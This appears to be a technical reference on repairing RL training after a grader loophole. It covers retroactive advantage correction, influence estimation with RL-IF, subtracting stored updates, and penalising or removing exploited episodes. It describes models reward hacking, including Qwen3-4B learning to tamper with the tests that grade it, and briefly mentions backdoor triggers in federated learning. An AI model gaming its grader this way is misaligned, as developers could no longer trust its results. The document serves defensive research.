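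### From a late reward to a correction

The trainer puts each answer that is waiting for its accurate reward in a queue. When that reward arrives, the trainer computes

correction = age weight × gain × clipped importance weight × (late reward − early reward)

The age weight is e^(−Δ/1000) by default, where Δ is how many updates late the reward arrives. The gain is a constant, normally 1. RAC caps the importance weight at 1.

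Suppose the quick grader gave an answer a reward of 1, but twenty updates later the slow grader gives it 0, and the current policy is 0.9 times as likely as the logging policy to write that answer. The correction is 0.98 × 1 × 0.9 × (−1), or about −0.88, and the trainer adds it to an advantage in the next update. Each slow grader, which Raj calls a channel, has its own delays and produces its own corrections.

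The choice of "early reward" matters for methods that compare answers within a group. The table applies RAC's formula to the four answers at the start of this reference, with every weight set to 1.

| Answer | Early reward | Late reward | Late − early | Late − early, minus the group mean | Late − mean early reward of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploited) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.33 |
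| 2 (honest, right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.67 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.67 |

The plain difference corrects only the exploited answer. Subtracting the group's mean correction gives exactly the difference between the old and corrected Dr. GRPO advantages, so a developer who trains with Dr. GRPO could recover the whole missing adjustment. Raj also allows the version in the last column, which compares each late reward with the other answers' early rewards. That version is a poor choice here because the old update had already pushed the two wrong answers down too far, and it pushes them down again.

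### Which answer the correction changes

A policy gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, so the effect of a correction depends on which answer's advantage the trainer adds it to.

RAC takes its clipped weight from V-trace, which *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced for game-playing agents that generate experience on many machines using slightly outdated copies of the policy. V-trace multiplies the weight and the advantage estimate by the gradient of the log-probability of the action the agent took. A late reward would then change the probability of the behaviour that earned it.

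Raj instead adds the correction to the advantage of a later update, which the trainer computes from new answers. This is clearest in the paper's test on language-model answers, where Raj puts 500 prompts in order and adds the correction for one prompt to the advantage of a later one. Raj also describes the method as a two-line patch to the reward manager, with one line for the queue and one for an addition. According to Yuyang Ding's *Reward Loop* (2026), the reward manager in verl returns scores for the answers in a newly generated batch, so a patch that only adds numbers there changes the scores of the new answers.

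A correction attached to an unrelated new answer has no effect on average. If the correction is δ, it adds δ · ∇ log π(y) to the update, where y is the new answer. Averaged over the answers that the current policy might write, this is

δ · Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = δ · Σ ∇π(y) = δ · ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The correction acts as a baseline, so it changes only the noise in the update. For example, the −1 from an old exploit might land on a new honest solution with an advantage of +0.9. The update then pushes that honest solution slightly down, and nothing in it discourages the exploit.

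In a tiny problem, a trainer could hold each correction until the same action comes up again. A language model almost never repeats a long answer word for word, so the trainer has to keep the old answer's tokens and log-probabilities in the queue and put that answer back in the batch, with the correction as its advantage. This is a form of replay, and it takes more than two lines of code and one addition. The loophole calculations below assume this form of replay.

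Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023) had already attached late rewards to the right actions in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*. They adapted PPO by dividing the new probability of each stored action by its probability under either the logging policy or the policy at the start of the update, whichever is larger. When an update begins, this ratio equals the importance weight capped at 1, which RAC also uses.

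They tested it on eight simulated control tasks, with rewards arriving 100,000 steps late in runs of 5 million steps. It did better than PPO with ordinary importance ratios on at least four tasks and about as well on the rest, except for one very noisy task. This is reasonable evidence for capped weights when rewards are moderately late, although the delay was only 2% of each run.

### The theorem about the sum of corrections

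Raj proves a result about the total of all corrections from one slow grader:

expected sum of corrections = (1 − η) × expected sum of (late reward − early reward)

Here η is the share of the correction that goes missing because the age weight shrinks it or some rewards never arrive. The proof needs these conditions:

- For any given situation and action, the clipped importance weight averages 1.
- Once the situation and action are known, the clipped weight is independent of the gap between the two rewards.
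- To make η zero, every late reward has to arrive, and the age weight times the gain has to average 1 over the delays. If every reward is late by the same amount, the developer can set the gain to 1 divided by the age weight.

The theorem requires the clipped weight to average 1. With a cap of 1, that happens only if every weight is 1, so the theorem is exact only when the policy has not moved away from the stored answers. Raj acknowledges that the average weight falls below 1 as the policy drifts, by an amount equal to the total variation distance between the old and current policies (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). Raj cites a second result to argue that this shortfall stays bounded, but that result compares the corrected and uncorrected policies at the same update. It doesn't limit how far the policy has moved since it generated the stored answers.

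### A table of six actions

The main experiment uses a problem with 3 states and 2 actions per state, small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. The early reward is the true reward plus random noise, and the late reward is exact. Raj measured how far the resulting policy was from the best one, averaged over 50 random seeds for the problem, with 1,000 trials per seed. The table shows the comparison when there are two slow graders and the average delay is 25 updates.

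| Method | Remaining bias | Bias cut by a factor of | 95% interval for the factor | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rewards only | 0.045 | 1 | – | 1× |
| Wait for the late rewards | 0.0017 | 27.1 | 20.3 to 98.7 | 26× |
| RAC | 0.0009 | 47.9 | 20.9 to 151.3 | 1× |

Raj concludes that RAC reduces the bias more than waiting does, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, and it would be odd for a correction to do better than having the right reward from the start. When Raj removed the age weight, RAC's factor fell to 27.1, with the same interval as waiting, so its whole lead over waiting came from the age weight.

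According to the theorem, the age weight should make the result slightly worse. At the delays tested (5, 20 and 50 updates), it removes between 0.5% and 5% of each correction. Raj credits the lead to the clipping and to the way RAC adds its corrections, but clipping can't have contributed. The benchmark sets every importance weight to 1, as if the policy had not changed before the late rewards arrived, and removing the clip changed nothing. The experiment does support the more modest claim that, without any drift, adding corrections later is about as accurate as waiting and takes a twenty-sixth of the time.

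The factor of 47.9 is also near the top of the range. Over five random problems of each size, the average reduction factor was 17.9 with 3 states and 2 actions, 15.5 with 5 states and 3 actions, 7.0 with 10 and 5, and 4.7 with 20 and 8. Even the largest of these problems has only 160 state-action pairs.

For language-model training, Raj reports only the running time. RAC caused no measurable slowdown on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Raj leaves testing whether RAC improves the trained model to later work. The test with 500 prompts involved no training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote one answer to each prompt, a trained reward model supplied the late rewards, and an untrained scoring layer on a second language model supplied the early ones. Raj then compared the resulting advantages with those that immediate accurate rewards would have given. With a fixed delay of 5, RAC raised the cosine similarity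 between the two from −0.22 to 0.73 and reduced the size of the error by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of random delay, the error reduction factors were 0.96 and 1.02, which is no real improvement.

Matching each correction to the right answer may have contributed little to the higher similarity. If one grader usually scores answers higher than the other by a similar amount, the gap measured on any answer will roughly correct any other. With an exploit, the two graders agree on most answers and disagree sharply on a few, so the correction has to be applied to those few.

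### Treating the old grade as the early reward

Raj discusses slow graders, not loopholes. But a developer could treat the faulty grade as the early reward and the repaired grade as the late one, and the formula would then produce a correction for every re-scored episode. What follows is inferred from the formula, since nobody has tested RAC this way.

In the earlier example, a model's exploit rate grew from 10% to 80% after it produced 1,000 logged episodes. The importance weights are 8 for exploits, 1/3 for honest solutions and 1/6 for failures. The repaired grader changes only the exploits' rewards, from 1 to 0.

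| Behaviour | Logged episodes | Change in reward | Uncapped weight | Capped weight | Total correction, uncapped | Total correction, capped | Capped, 1,000 updates late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 100 | −1 | 8 | 1 | −800 | −100 | −37 |
| Honest solution | 300 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 600 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the age weight, RAC delivers the full correction, even though the average capped weight is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3 and the theorem requires 1. The capped corrections add up to −100, which equals the theorem's target, the total change in reward. The low weights don't reduce this sum because they all belong to honest solutions and failures, which have nothing to correct. With the version of the formula that compares each answer with the others in its group, those answers would have corrections too, and the low weights would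 shrink them.

The total of −100 is right for the old policy, but the current one would exploit on 800 of 1,000 attempts, and the cap removes the factor of 8 that would account for the increase. Espeholt and colleagues give a formula for the policy that a capped weight in effect evaluates, which lies between the old policy and the current one. For each behaviour, the formula takes the smaller of the current probability and the cap times the old probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a cap of 1, that gives 0.1 for each of the three behaviours, or one third each after rescaling. The capped weights therefore evaluate a policy that exploits on 33% of attempts, although the current one exploits on 80%.

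Age reduces the correction further. The default age weight is about 0.94 after 64 updates, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.0003 after 8,000. Sixty-four updates is a long delay in work on stale data. *COPC* (2026), which corrects both the weight of old answers and the estimate of their advantages, is notable for keeping its gains on data from policies 64 updates old.

If every correction were 1,000 updates late, a gain of about 2.7 would restore the full total. But when someone finds a loophole near the end of a run, the log contains episodes of every age, and no single gain restores the full total for all of them. The default setting gives almost no weight to the earliest exploits, although those started the habit. Setting the age weight to 1 throughout would be simpler, and Raj's experiment gives no strong reason to keep the age weighting.

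The corrections would also arrive all at once, whereas RAC's queue is designed for a small, steady flow. In a run with 512 answers per update and an exploit rate of 10%, 1,000 updates leave 51,200 answers to correct, or 100 full batches. By the later batches, the model will have changed again and the developer will have to recompute the importance weights. Adding all the corrections to a single batch of new answers, as in Raj's test on prompts, would lower the average advantage by about 60 even after age weighting, while ordinary advantages are around 1 or 2.

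### A balanced sum and an unbalanced model

A sum of corrections can match the total reward error exactly while most of the exploit's effect stays in the weights. Consider a model with a single adjustable number, θ, that determines the probability p of exploiting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The gradient of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p. Suppose the model exploits once when p is 0.1, and the faulty grader gives a reward of 1. With no baseline, the update raises θ by 0.9 times the step size. Later, when p is 0.8, the developer applies a correction of −1 to the same episode. The gradient is now only 0.2, so the correction lowers θ by 0.2 times the step size. The rewards cancel, but the two updates leave a net increase of 0.7 times the step size. An uncapped weight of 8 would have lowered θ by 1.6 times the step size, more than reversing the first update.

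Real models have many more weights, but the same thing happens whenever the gradient at the current weights differs from the gradient at the old ones. The theorem is about reward totals, and Raj points out that it holds for any model or optimiser. Because it is so general, it can't be used to predict where the weights end up.

It also leaves out the effect of the exploit on later data. Each later exploited episode can get its own correction, but no correction makes up for the missing honest attempts the model would have made if the exploit had not spread. Liu and colleagues analyse two routes, through later updates and through later samples, and RAC's theorem covers neither.

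A guarantee about the model's performance is harder to get. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Lancewicki and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy. The part of the bound due to delay grows with √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If 10,000 episodes each get their rewards 100 episodes late, D is 1 million and √D is 1,000, or 0.1 per episode before constants and the factor for episode length. If all the rewards arrive at the end, D is about 50 million and √D about 7,100, or 0.7 per episode. Loss is at most 1 per step, so the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. A loophole found late is worse still, because the learner has been training on wrong rewards in the meantime, not just waiting for the right ones.

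RAC would fit better as part of an audit that runs alongside training. A developer could use a quick grader for every update and send the same answers to a slower exploit check that returns results within about 20 updates. The age weight would then be about 0.98. If the model's behaviour had shifted by only 1% in total variation distance, the average capped weight would be 0.99, so the theorem's conditions would nearly hold. Each correction would still have to be applied to the answer that earned it. The check would also have to recognise the exploit already, so it would miss any loophole that nobody has thought to look for.

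## Estimating what one exploited episode did to the final policy: RL-IF

Retroactive Advantage Correction can balance the reward totals while leaving most of an exploit's effect in the weights. Judging a correction requires knowing what the weights would have been without the error. In principle, a developer could return to the update that used the exploited episode, leave the episode out, and repeat the rest of the run, with the changed model generating new episodes. The policy at the end of that second run is the ideal correction for the episode.

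Repeating a run for every suspicious episode would take far too much compute. RL-IF, which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, estimates the result of a rerun from the original run's stored data and weights.

### Leaving one record out

RL-IF estimates a leave-one-out difference:

influence of z = f(final weights without z) − f(actual final weights)

Here z is one use of one training record in one update. In control tasks a record is a single step of an episode, and in language-model training it is a whole answer. The function f scores the final policy, and lower is better, so a negative influence means the final policy would have scored better without z.

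To compute f, Liu and colleagues generate new episodes with the final policy and estimate the advantage of every action. They multiply each advantage by the action's log-probability and negate the average. They also prove that, for small changes in the weights, the influence of z is approximately the expected reward of the actual policy minus the expected reward of the policy without z.

If those advantages come from the faulty grader, exploits have high advantages, so the method would rate the episodes that taught the exploit as the most useful ones in the log. A developer would have to score the final policy's new episodes with the repaired grader and refit the value network that PPO uses to estimate advantages, since it learned from the old rewards. The stored updates should keep their old rewards, because the aim is to trace the effect of those rewards.

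### How the change travels through later updates

In each round of training, the trainer goes through a new batch of data in several updates. Each update subtracts the average gradient of a loss ℓ, multiplied by the learning rate η. If the update uses b records, leaving out z changes the weights θ right after that update by

Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The sign is positive because the trainer had subtracted this gradient. For the rest of the round, the trainer uses the same data, but the weights are slightly different and so are the gradients. Liu and colleagues call this the optimization effect:

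new Δ = A · Δ, with A = I − (η/b) · H

I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, summed over the records in the update. Multiplying H by Δ gives the change in the gradients when the weights shift by Δ.

From the next round on, the shifted policy also produces different data. This sampling effect adds a second term:

new Δ = A · Δ + B · Δ₀, with B = −(η/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x) · ∇log P(x | θ₀)ᵀ

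θ₀ is the weights at the start of the round, when the policy produced the round's data, and Δ₀ is the change in them. The sum runs over the records x in the update, and P(x | θ₀) is the probability of producing x. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a matrix. Together, B · Δ₀ measures how much more or less often each record would have turned up, multiplied by the push that the record gives.

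After the last update, the estimate is the gradient of f times the final Δ. Liu and colleagues calculate backwards from the gradient of f, so one pass through the training run scores every record, but that pass needs the weights from every update. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes per update, or about 115 terabytes for a run of 8,200 updates.

Leaving an episode out also differs from grading it correctly, because a correct grade would have discouraged the exploit. The formulas suggest a simple adaptation, starting from the difference between the corrected update and the old one, but Liu and colleagues don't test it. For a GRPO group, that difference includes every answer whose advantage changed, not just the exploited one.

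### A run with one adjustable number

When the model has a single weight, A and B are ordinary numbers. The model from the discussion of Retroactive Advantage Correction is an example. It exploits with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), starting at 10%. The faulty grader gives each exploit a reward of 1 and every other attempt 0, and there is no baseline. The learning rate is 4, and each round has one update on 100 episodes. We assume that every batch contains the expected number of exploits.

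Each of the ten exploits in the first batch raises θ by (4/100) × 0.9 = 0.036, so leaving one out gives Δ = −0.036. In later rounds, A = 1 − 4p²(1 − p) and B = 4p(1 − p)², where p is the exploit rate when the round starts.

| After update | Exploit rate | A | B | Δ with both effects | Δ with optimization effect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | – | – | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| 2 | 20.4% | 0.93 | 0.41 | −0.048 | −0.034 |
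| 3 | 32.9% | 0.87 | 0.52 | −0.067 | −0.029 |
| 4 | 54.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.087 | −0.021 |

Repeating the whole run without that episode gives a change of −0.088 after four updates, so the estimate with both effects is almost exact. The exploit rate would have been 52.0% instead of 54.2%.

A model that exploits slightly less learns slightly more from each exploit, which narrows the gap between the two runs. But it also produces fewer exploits to learn from, which widens the gap. At low exploit rates the second effect is much stronger, and an estimate that ignored it would be about four times too small after four updates.

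The example uses the plain policy gradient. PPO's loss contains the ratio of new to old probabilities, and in a problem this simple that ratio would introduce the same growth into A. The size of the sampling term therefore depends partly on which loss is used.

### Agreement with real retraining

Removing one record from a real run changes the final policy so little that random variation between runs hides the effect, so Liu and colleagues removed many records at once. They used two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and two consecutive rounds of PPO with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained without each subset 32 times, and let the changed policy collect new data each time. They compared the measured effect of removing each subset with the sum of its records' estimated influences.

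| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients and ignores later training | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the estimates put the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 means they do no better than chance. A correlation of 0.2 is better than chance but weak, since it accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks. It could justify dropping the tenth of a large dataset that the estimates rate worst, but not a claim about what one episode did. Noise in the retraining may explain some of the shortfall from 1.

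Dropping the sampling effect changed the correlations by at most 0.001. Liu and colleagues also prove that, over H later rounds, the gap between the versions with and without it is at most (e^α · H^α − 1) times the largest possible optimization effect, where α grows with the learning rate, the gradients and the policy's sensitivity to its weights. With 100 rounds, the limit is about 6% of that effect for α = 0.01, but more than 15 times the effect for α = 0.5, which is too large to be useful. The proof also assumes that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removed record, which no schedule can satisfy for every record at once.

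The result was different on FrozenLake, a small grid that an agent has to cross without falling into a hole. There the researchers could use 256 retraining runs to measure the effect of single removals. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 for the estimate that included both the optimization and sampling effects, 0.46 for the optimization effect alone, and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors for the last two were about 0.16, so the ranking is uncertain. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger sampling effect to a learning rate 50 times higher than on the robot tasks and a loss with much less curvature. They leave open when sampling effects become dominant.

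### Filtering with the scores: RINSE

RINSE, the filtering method that Liu and colleagues built on these scores, goes back to a checkpoint and trains again on stored data:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average reward falls, and keep all the data and weights.
2. Score every record with the optimization-only version of RL-IF, using the last policy as the reference.
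3. Remove a set share of the records with negative scores, usually the worst 10%.
4. Return to the weights from before the first of these rounds and train through the remaining stored data, with a penalty that limits how far the policy drifts.

The researchers compared RINSE with standard PPO on six tasks, using three random seeds. The table gives the average data and time RINSE needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of standard PPO's best score, as a percentage of what PPO needed.

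| Task | Data needed | Time needed | Best reward, PPO | Best reward, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 75% | 103% | 734 | 1,643 |
| HalfCheetah | 45% | 64% | 1,317 | 1,470 |
| LunarLander | 50% | 90% | 99 | 195 |
| BipedalWalker | 47% | 68% | 48 | 146 |
| Hopper | 64% | 89% | 365 | 431 |
| FrozenLake | 54% | 116% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gains in data efficiency are considerable given how weakly the scores correlate with retraining. Much of the gain in time is lost, however, because scoring and retraining make each round take 62% to 128% longer. Removing more records was risky, since on HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the negative records gave worse final results than removing none.

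They also trained the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. One classifier supplied the rewards and a different one measured toxicity, to guard against improvements that showed up only in the first one's scores. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast in clock time as standard training. At equal toxicity, the model trained with RINSE wrote slightly more fluent and varied text than the standard model.

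Step 4 is the most interesting part for a developer with a re-scored log, because it removes the bad records' original updates from the weights instead of trying to counteract them. But it reaches back only a few rounds. Longer windows, up to ten rounds, gave no further benefit on Ant or HalfCheetah and sometimes did slight harm. Liu and colleagues warn that over long windows the stored data no longer match the policy that trains on them. None of the experiments had a faulty grader.

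### Scoring within a single round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) described an earlier method in *A Snapshot of Influence* that scores each record's effect only within its own round. They multiplied the record's gradient by the gradient of a score for the whole policy. A negative product means that the record pushed the policy away from a higher score. They did not follow records into later rounds because the next round depends on random sampling, which has no gradient to follow, and they warned that errors from ignoring this dependence could compound from round to round. They acknowledge that their scores have no clear interpretation as the effect of removing a record.

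The most harmful records in the RL-IF tests had bad advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, these were often moves away from the goal with a positive advantage or moves towards it with a negative one. An exploited episode also has an advantage with the wrong sign, but RL-IF couldn't find it under a faulty grader, because the method takes its standard of good behaviour from the same batch of data, where the exploit looks good.

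Their filter, IIF, removes a share of the negative records before each round's updates. The table shows how many fewer training rounds, on average, IIF needed to match standard PPO's performance.

| Share of negative records removed | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
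| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Removing every negative record saved the most rounds on MiniGrid and the fewest on LunarLander. Hu and colleagues also report that it led to less stable training and worse final performance. They think this is because the effect of removing several records isn't the sum of their individual influences. Suppose two records each raise a weight by 1, taking it from 0 to 2, and the best value is 1. Removing either record helps, so both have negative scores, but removing both returns the weight to 0, which is as far from the best value as 2.

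I-PPO (April 2026) uses a standard of good behaviour from outside the training data. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) scored each episode by comparing its gradient with the gradient from a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. They dropped every episode with a negative score and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 69.9% correctly after I-PPO, compared with 59.1% after ordinary PPO. Across five models and three tests, I-PPO beat PPO on nearly every measure. The error bars come from five runs of each trained model, so they may not cover variation between training runs.

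Because the validation set doesn't depend on the grader, an exploited episode could get a negative score even if the faulty grader rewards it. Shu and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among correct answers, those with negative scores more often had nonsensical steps, faulty logic or missing calculations. GPT-4o labelled the episodes and agreed with human judgement on 93 of the 100 that were checked. But reaching the right answer by bad reasoning is mild compared with editing the test file, and nobody has tested I-PPO on episodes where the model does that.

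Both filters act on the current batch before the trainer uses it. They could slow the growth of an exploit during continued training, but they don't undo earlier updates.

### Thousands of exploits from one discovery

Nobody has applied RL-IF to a run with a known loophole, so we can only infer whether the sampling effect would stay small there. The robot tests give little reason to expect that, because they removed random records, which push the policy in many different directions, and followed the effects over only two rounds. Exploited episodes all push the same way, and each one makes further exploits more likely. In the one-parameter run, the sampling effect is (1 − p)/p times as large as the shrinking caused by the optimization effect, where p is the exploit rate. This ratio is 9 at an exploit rate of 10% and 99 at 1%, so the sampling effect dominates most when the exploit is still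 rare. FrozenLake is the closest of the tested tasks to a loophole, since its agent earns nothing until it finds the goal, and the sampling effect did seem to matter there.

A second difficulty is that the final policy's behavior may not depend on any single episode. If the one-parameter run continues for eight updates, the exploit rate reaches 93%. Leaving out one exploit from the first batch would lower that by only about 0.15 percentage points, because the other exploits would have reinforced the same behavior. Without any of them, the rate would have stayed at 10%. Ranking episodes by leave-one-out influence could therefore make a loophole look harmless even when it dominated the run.

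Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. After four updates in the one-parameter run, the estimated influences of all the exploits add up to a change in θ of −3.45, while leaving them all out actually changes θ by −2.37. A developer who applied the total would reduce the exploit rate to 3.6%, instead of the 10% that leaving them out would give. In a real model, unlike this toy one, the excess change would also affect whatever else those weights control.

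The first exploit also involves luck, which a calculation based on small changes can't account for. If a model exploits once in 1,000 attempts and each update uses 512 episodes, it will find the loophole again after about two more updates, so leaving out the first exploit would only delay the spread. A more useful definition of the ideal correction for a loophole is therefore to correct every exploited episode at once and repeat the run from there with new episodes, which is close to retraining from an early checkpoint with the repaired grader.

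### Subtracting stored updates

If a developer has saved the change in the weights from every update, it is tempting to skip the estimate and subtract the bad ones. Researchers have tried this in other kinds of training. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, wanted to remove personal data from image classifiers. They kept a list of the examples in each batch and the weight change that the batch caused, then computed

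cleaned weights = final weights − sum of the changes from affected batches

They point out that this isn't equivalent to retraining, because the trainer computed the later changes on weights that the removed batches had already altered. In RL-IF's terms, subtraction removes the first Δ and ignores both A and B.

The error grows as training continues. If the developer subtracts the estimated effect of all ten exploits in the first batch of the one-parameter run, the exploit rate after two updates is 15.1%, compared with 13.7% if the run had never used them. After four updates, the rates are 45.2% and 32.9%.

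In the experiments by Graves and colleagues, accuracy stayed close to its original level when the subtraction affected no more than 1% of the batches, and fell quickly beyond that. When they removed about 6% of the batches, accuracy dropped, then recovered after a little more training. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that larger batches make the damage worse, which makes sense because each subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other examples in the batch. If a loophole is exploited in only 1% of episodes and each batch has 512 episodes, more than 99% of batches contain at least one exploit, so subtracting the affected batches would undo nearly all the training.

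Individual contributions are easier to separate in federated learning, where many devices, called clients, each compute an update from their own data and a server combines the updates into one model. If some clients turn out to be malicious, the server can identify exactly which updates to remove. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a method that subtracts those updates and then repairs the damaged model by training it to imitate the old one. The old model still has the malicious behavior, so a developer who used this method after finding a reward loophole would have to choose training prompts that don't bring out the exploit.

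Subtracting the malicious updates still leaves the honest ones, which the clients computed on a poisoned model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call this dependence forward coupling in *Federated Unlearning*. Their method, FedEraser, rebuilds the model from the start. It keeps the size of each honest client's stored update but gets a new direction by having the client briefly train the cleaned model. If clients do half the usual local training, and only every second round, this takes about a quarter as long as full retraining.

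FedRecover replaces most of that fresh training with a formula. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, estimate what an honest client would have sent to the cleaned model:

estimated update = stored update + H · (cleaned weights − original weights)

H is again a Hessian, which the server approximates from recent differences between the two runs, so this is the optimization effect applied to a whole run. The approximation errors can accumulate from round to round, so the server has clients compute exact updates at the start, at regular intervals, at the end, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. In a test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients had planted a hidden trigger that worked every time. FedRecover cut its success rate to 1%, the same as full retraining, with 88% less client computation on average. The proof that the recovered model stays close to a retrained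 one assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have.

Later methods modify this procedure. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) restarts from a stored model that the attack had barely affected, rather than from the beginning, and replays only selected parts of the history. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that inaccurate estimates can degrade the model over time. In its method, the server accepts an estimated update only if it is no further from the client's recent updates than those updates are from one another, and otherwise requests the exact update from the client.

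These recoveries work because the honest clients still have their data, which would have been the same without the attack. An on-policy log contains no such data. To get an exact update during recovery, the developer has to sample new answers from the cleaned model and score them with the repaired grader. The more often the recovery needs exact updates, the closer it comes to ordinary retraining.

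## Penalising, dropping or setting apart exploited episodes

A developer who replays a re-scored log, adds late corrections or retrains from an old checkpoint needs a new label for each exploited episode. So far that label has been the repaired grader's reward, usually 0. The developer could instead give the episode a lower reward than an honest failure, remove it from the batch, or let only certain added parameters learn from it and then delete those parameters.

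### One group under four labels

The table gives the GRPO advantages for the earlier group of four answers under each label.

| New label for answer 1 | Answer 1 (exploited) | Answer 2 (right) | Answers 3 and 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward of −1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Removed | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Set apart | +1.33, deletable parameters only | +1.33 | −0.67 |

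The last row follows GRAFT, a method that Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Answer 1 keeps its old reward but updates only the deletable parameters.

The labels differ more in effect when the exploit was the only success in its group. Giving it a reward of 0 or removing it then produces no update. A reward of −1 gives the exploit an advantage of −1.73 and each of the three failures +0.58. This discourages the exploit but also makes wrong answers more likely, because the group contains no correct ones.

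Even a negative reward produces no update if every answer in the group exploits. At an exploit rate of 80%, about 17% of groups of eight would consist entirely of exploits if exploits were spread at random, and more would if they clustered on hard prompts.

### Penalties and removal with a perfect detector

The most direct comparison of penalties and removal comes from a testbed of LeetCode programming problems. The testbed was first used in December 2025, and Wong, Engels and Nanda extended it in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). An answer earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The loophole lets an answer tamper with the tests that grade it.

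Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, tampered on 0.09% of attempts before training. In the December runs, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers on separate test problems were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem but also tampered.

The testbed also runs the real tests, so it can act as a perfect detector. The penalty took away the 3 points for passing, so an exploit earned the same reward as an honest failure that compiles. Over three random seeds, the penalty kept exploitation at about 0%, while removing exploited episodes let it rise to 0.9%. In the later experiments, which used ten seeds and 400 steps, exploitation broke out in four of the ten runs with removal, even though the detector removed every exploit.

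Removal still reinforced some tampering because answers that tampered but were also right didn't count as exploits and stayed in the batch. Suppose a prompt has ten answers, five of which tamper, and one answer in each half is right. Right answers score 1 and all others score 0. With the penalty, the average reward is 0.2, and the tampering answers get one advantage of +0.8 and four of −0.2 before scaling. These sum to zero, so tampering gets no net reinforcement. Removal takes out the four tampering answers that were wrong. The average of the remaining six is 0.33, the tampering answer gets +0.67, and the five honest ones sum to −0.67. Training then favours tampering, because the only tampering answer left is a right one.

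Some tampering answers that failed even the tests they had rewritten also stayed in the batch, which weakens the effect. But in the run that Wong and colleagues examined in detail, tampering answers that were not full exploits came to make up most of the remaining batch. A developer who removes exploited episodes from a log should therefore also look for the trick in episodes that deserved their reward.

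### What detector errors cost

Suppose a detector catches a share q of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. Passing the tests earns R, each flag costs P, and the model solves a share s of its honest attempts. On average, an exploit earns R − qP and an honest attempt earns sR − fP, so exploiting pays better on any problem where

s < 1 − (P/R) · (q − f)

In the testbed, P and R are both 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, exploiting gives a higher expected reward than trying to solve the problem when the model's solve rate is below 20%. At 70% accuracy, that threshold rises to 60%.

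Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% by the time exploits usually began to spread. Wong and colleagues estimated that, at that point and with a 90% accurate detector, the average reward was 0.8 for an exploit and 1.25 for an honest attempt, including the 0.5 for compiling. But on the hardest problems, which the model almost never solves, exploiting can still earn more. In December, one of the three runs with such a detector ended with a high exploit rate.

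Doubling the penalty would make exploiting unprofitable on every problem if the detector is 90% accurate, but it would also double the expected loss from false alarms. On any problem with a solve rate below 20%, where sR is less than fP, an honest attempt would then earn less than a trivial program that compiles and escapes the detector. Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they doubled a penalty that grew with the detector's score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve problems and produced only wrong answers. When penalties were light or rare, the model still learned the exploit.

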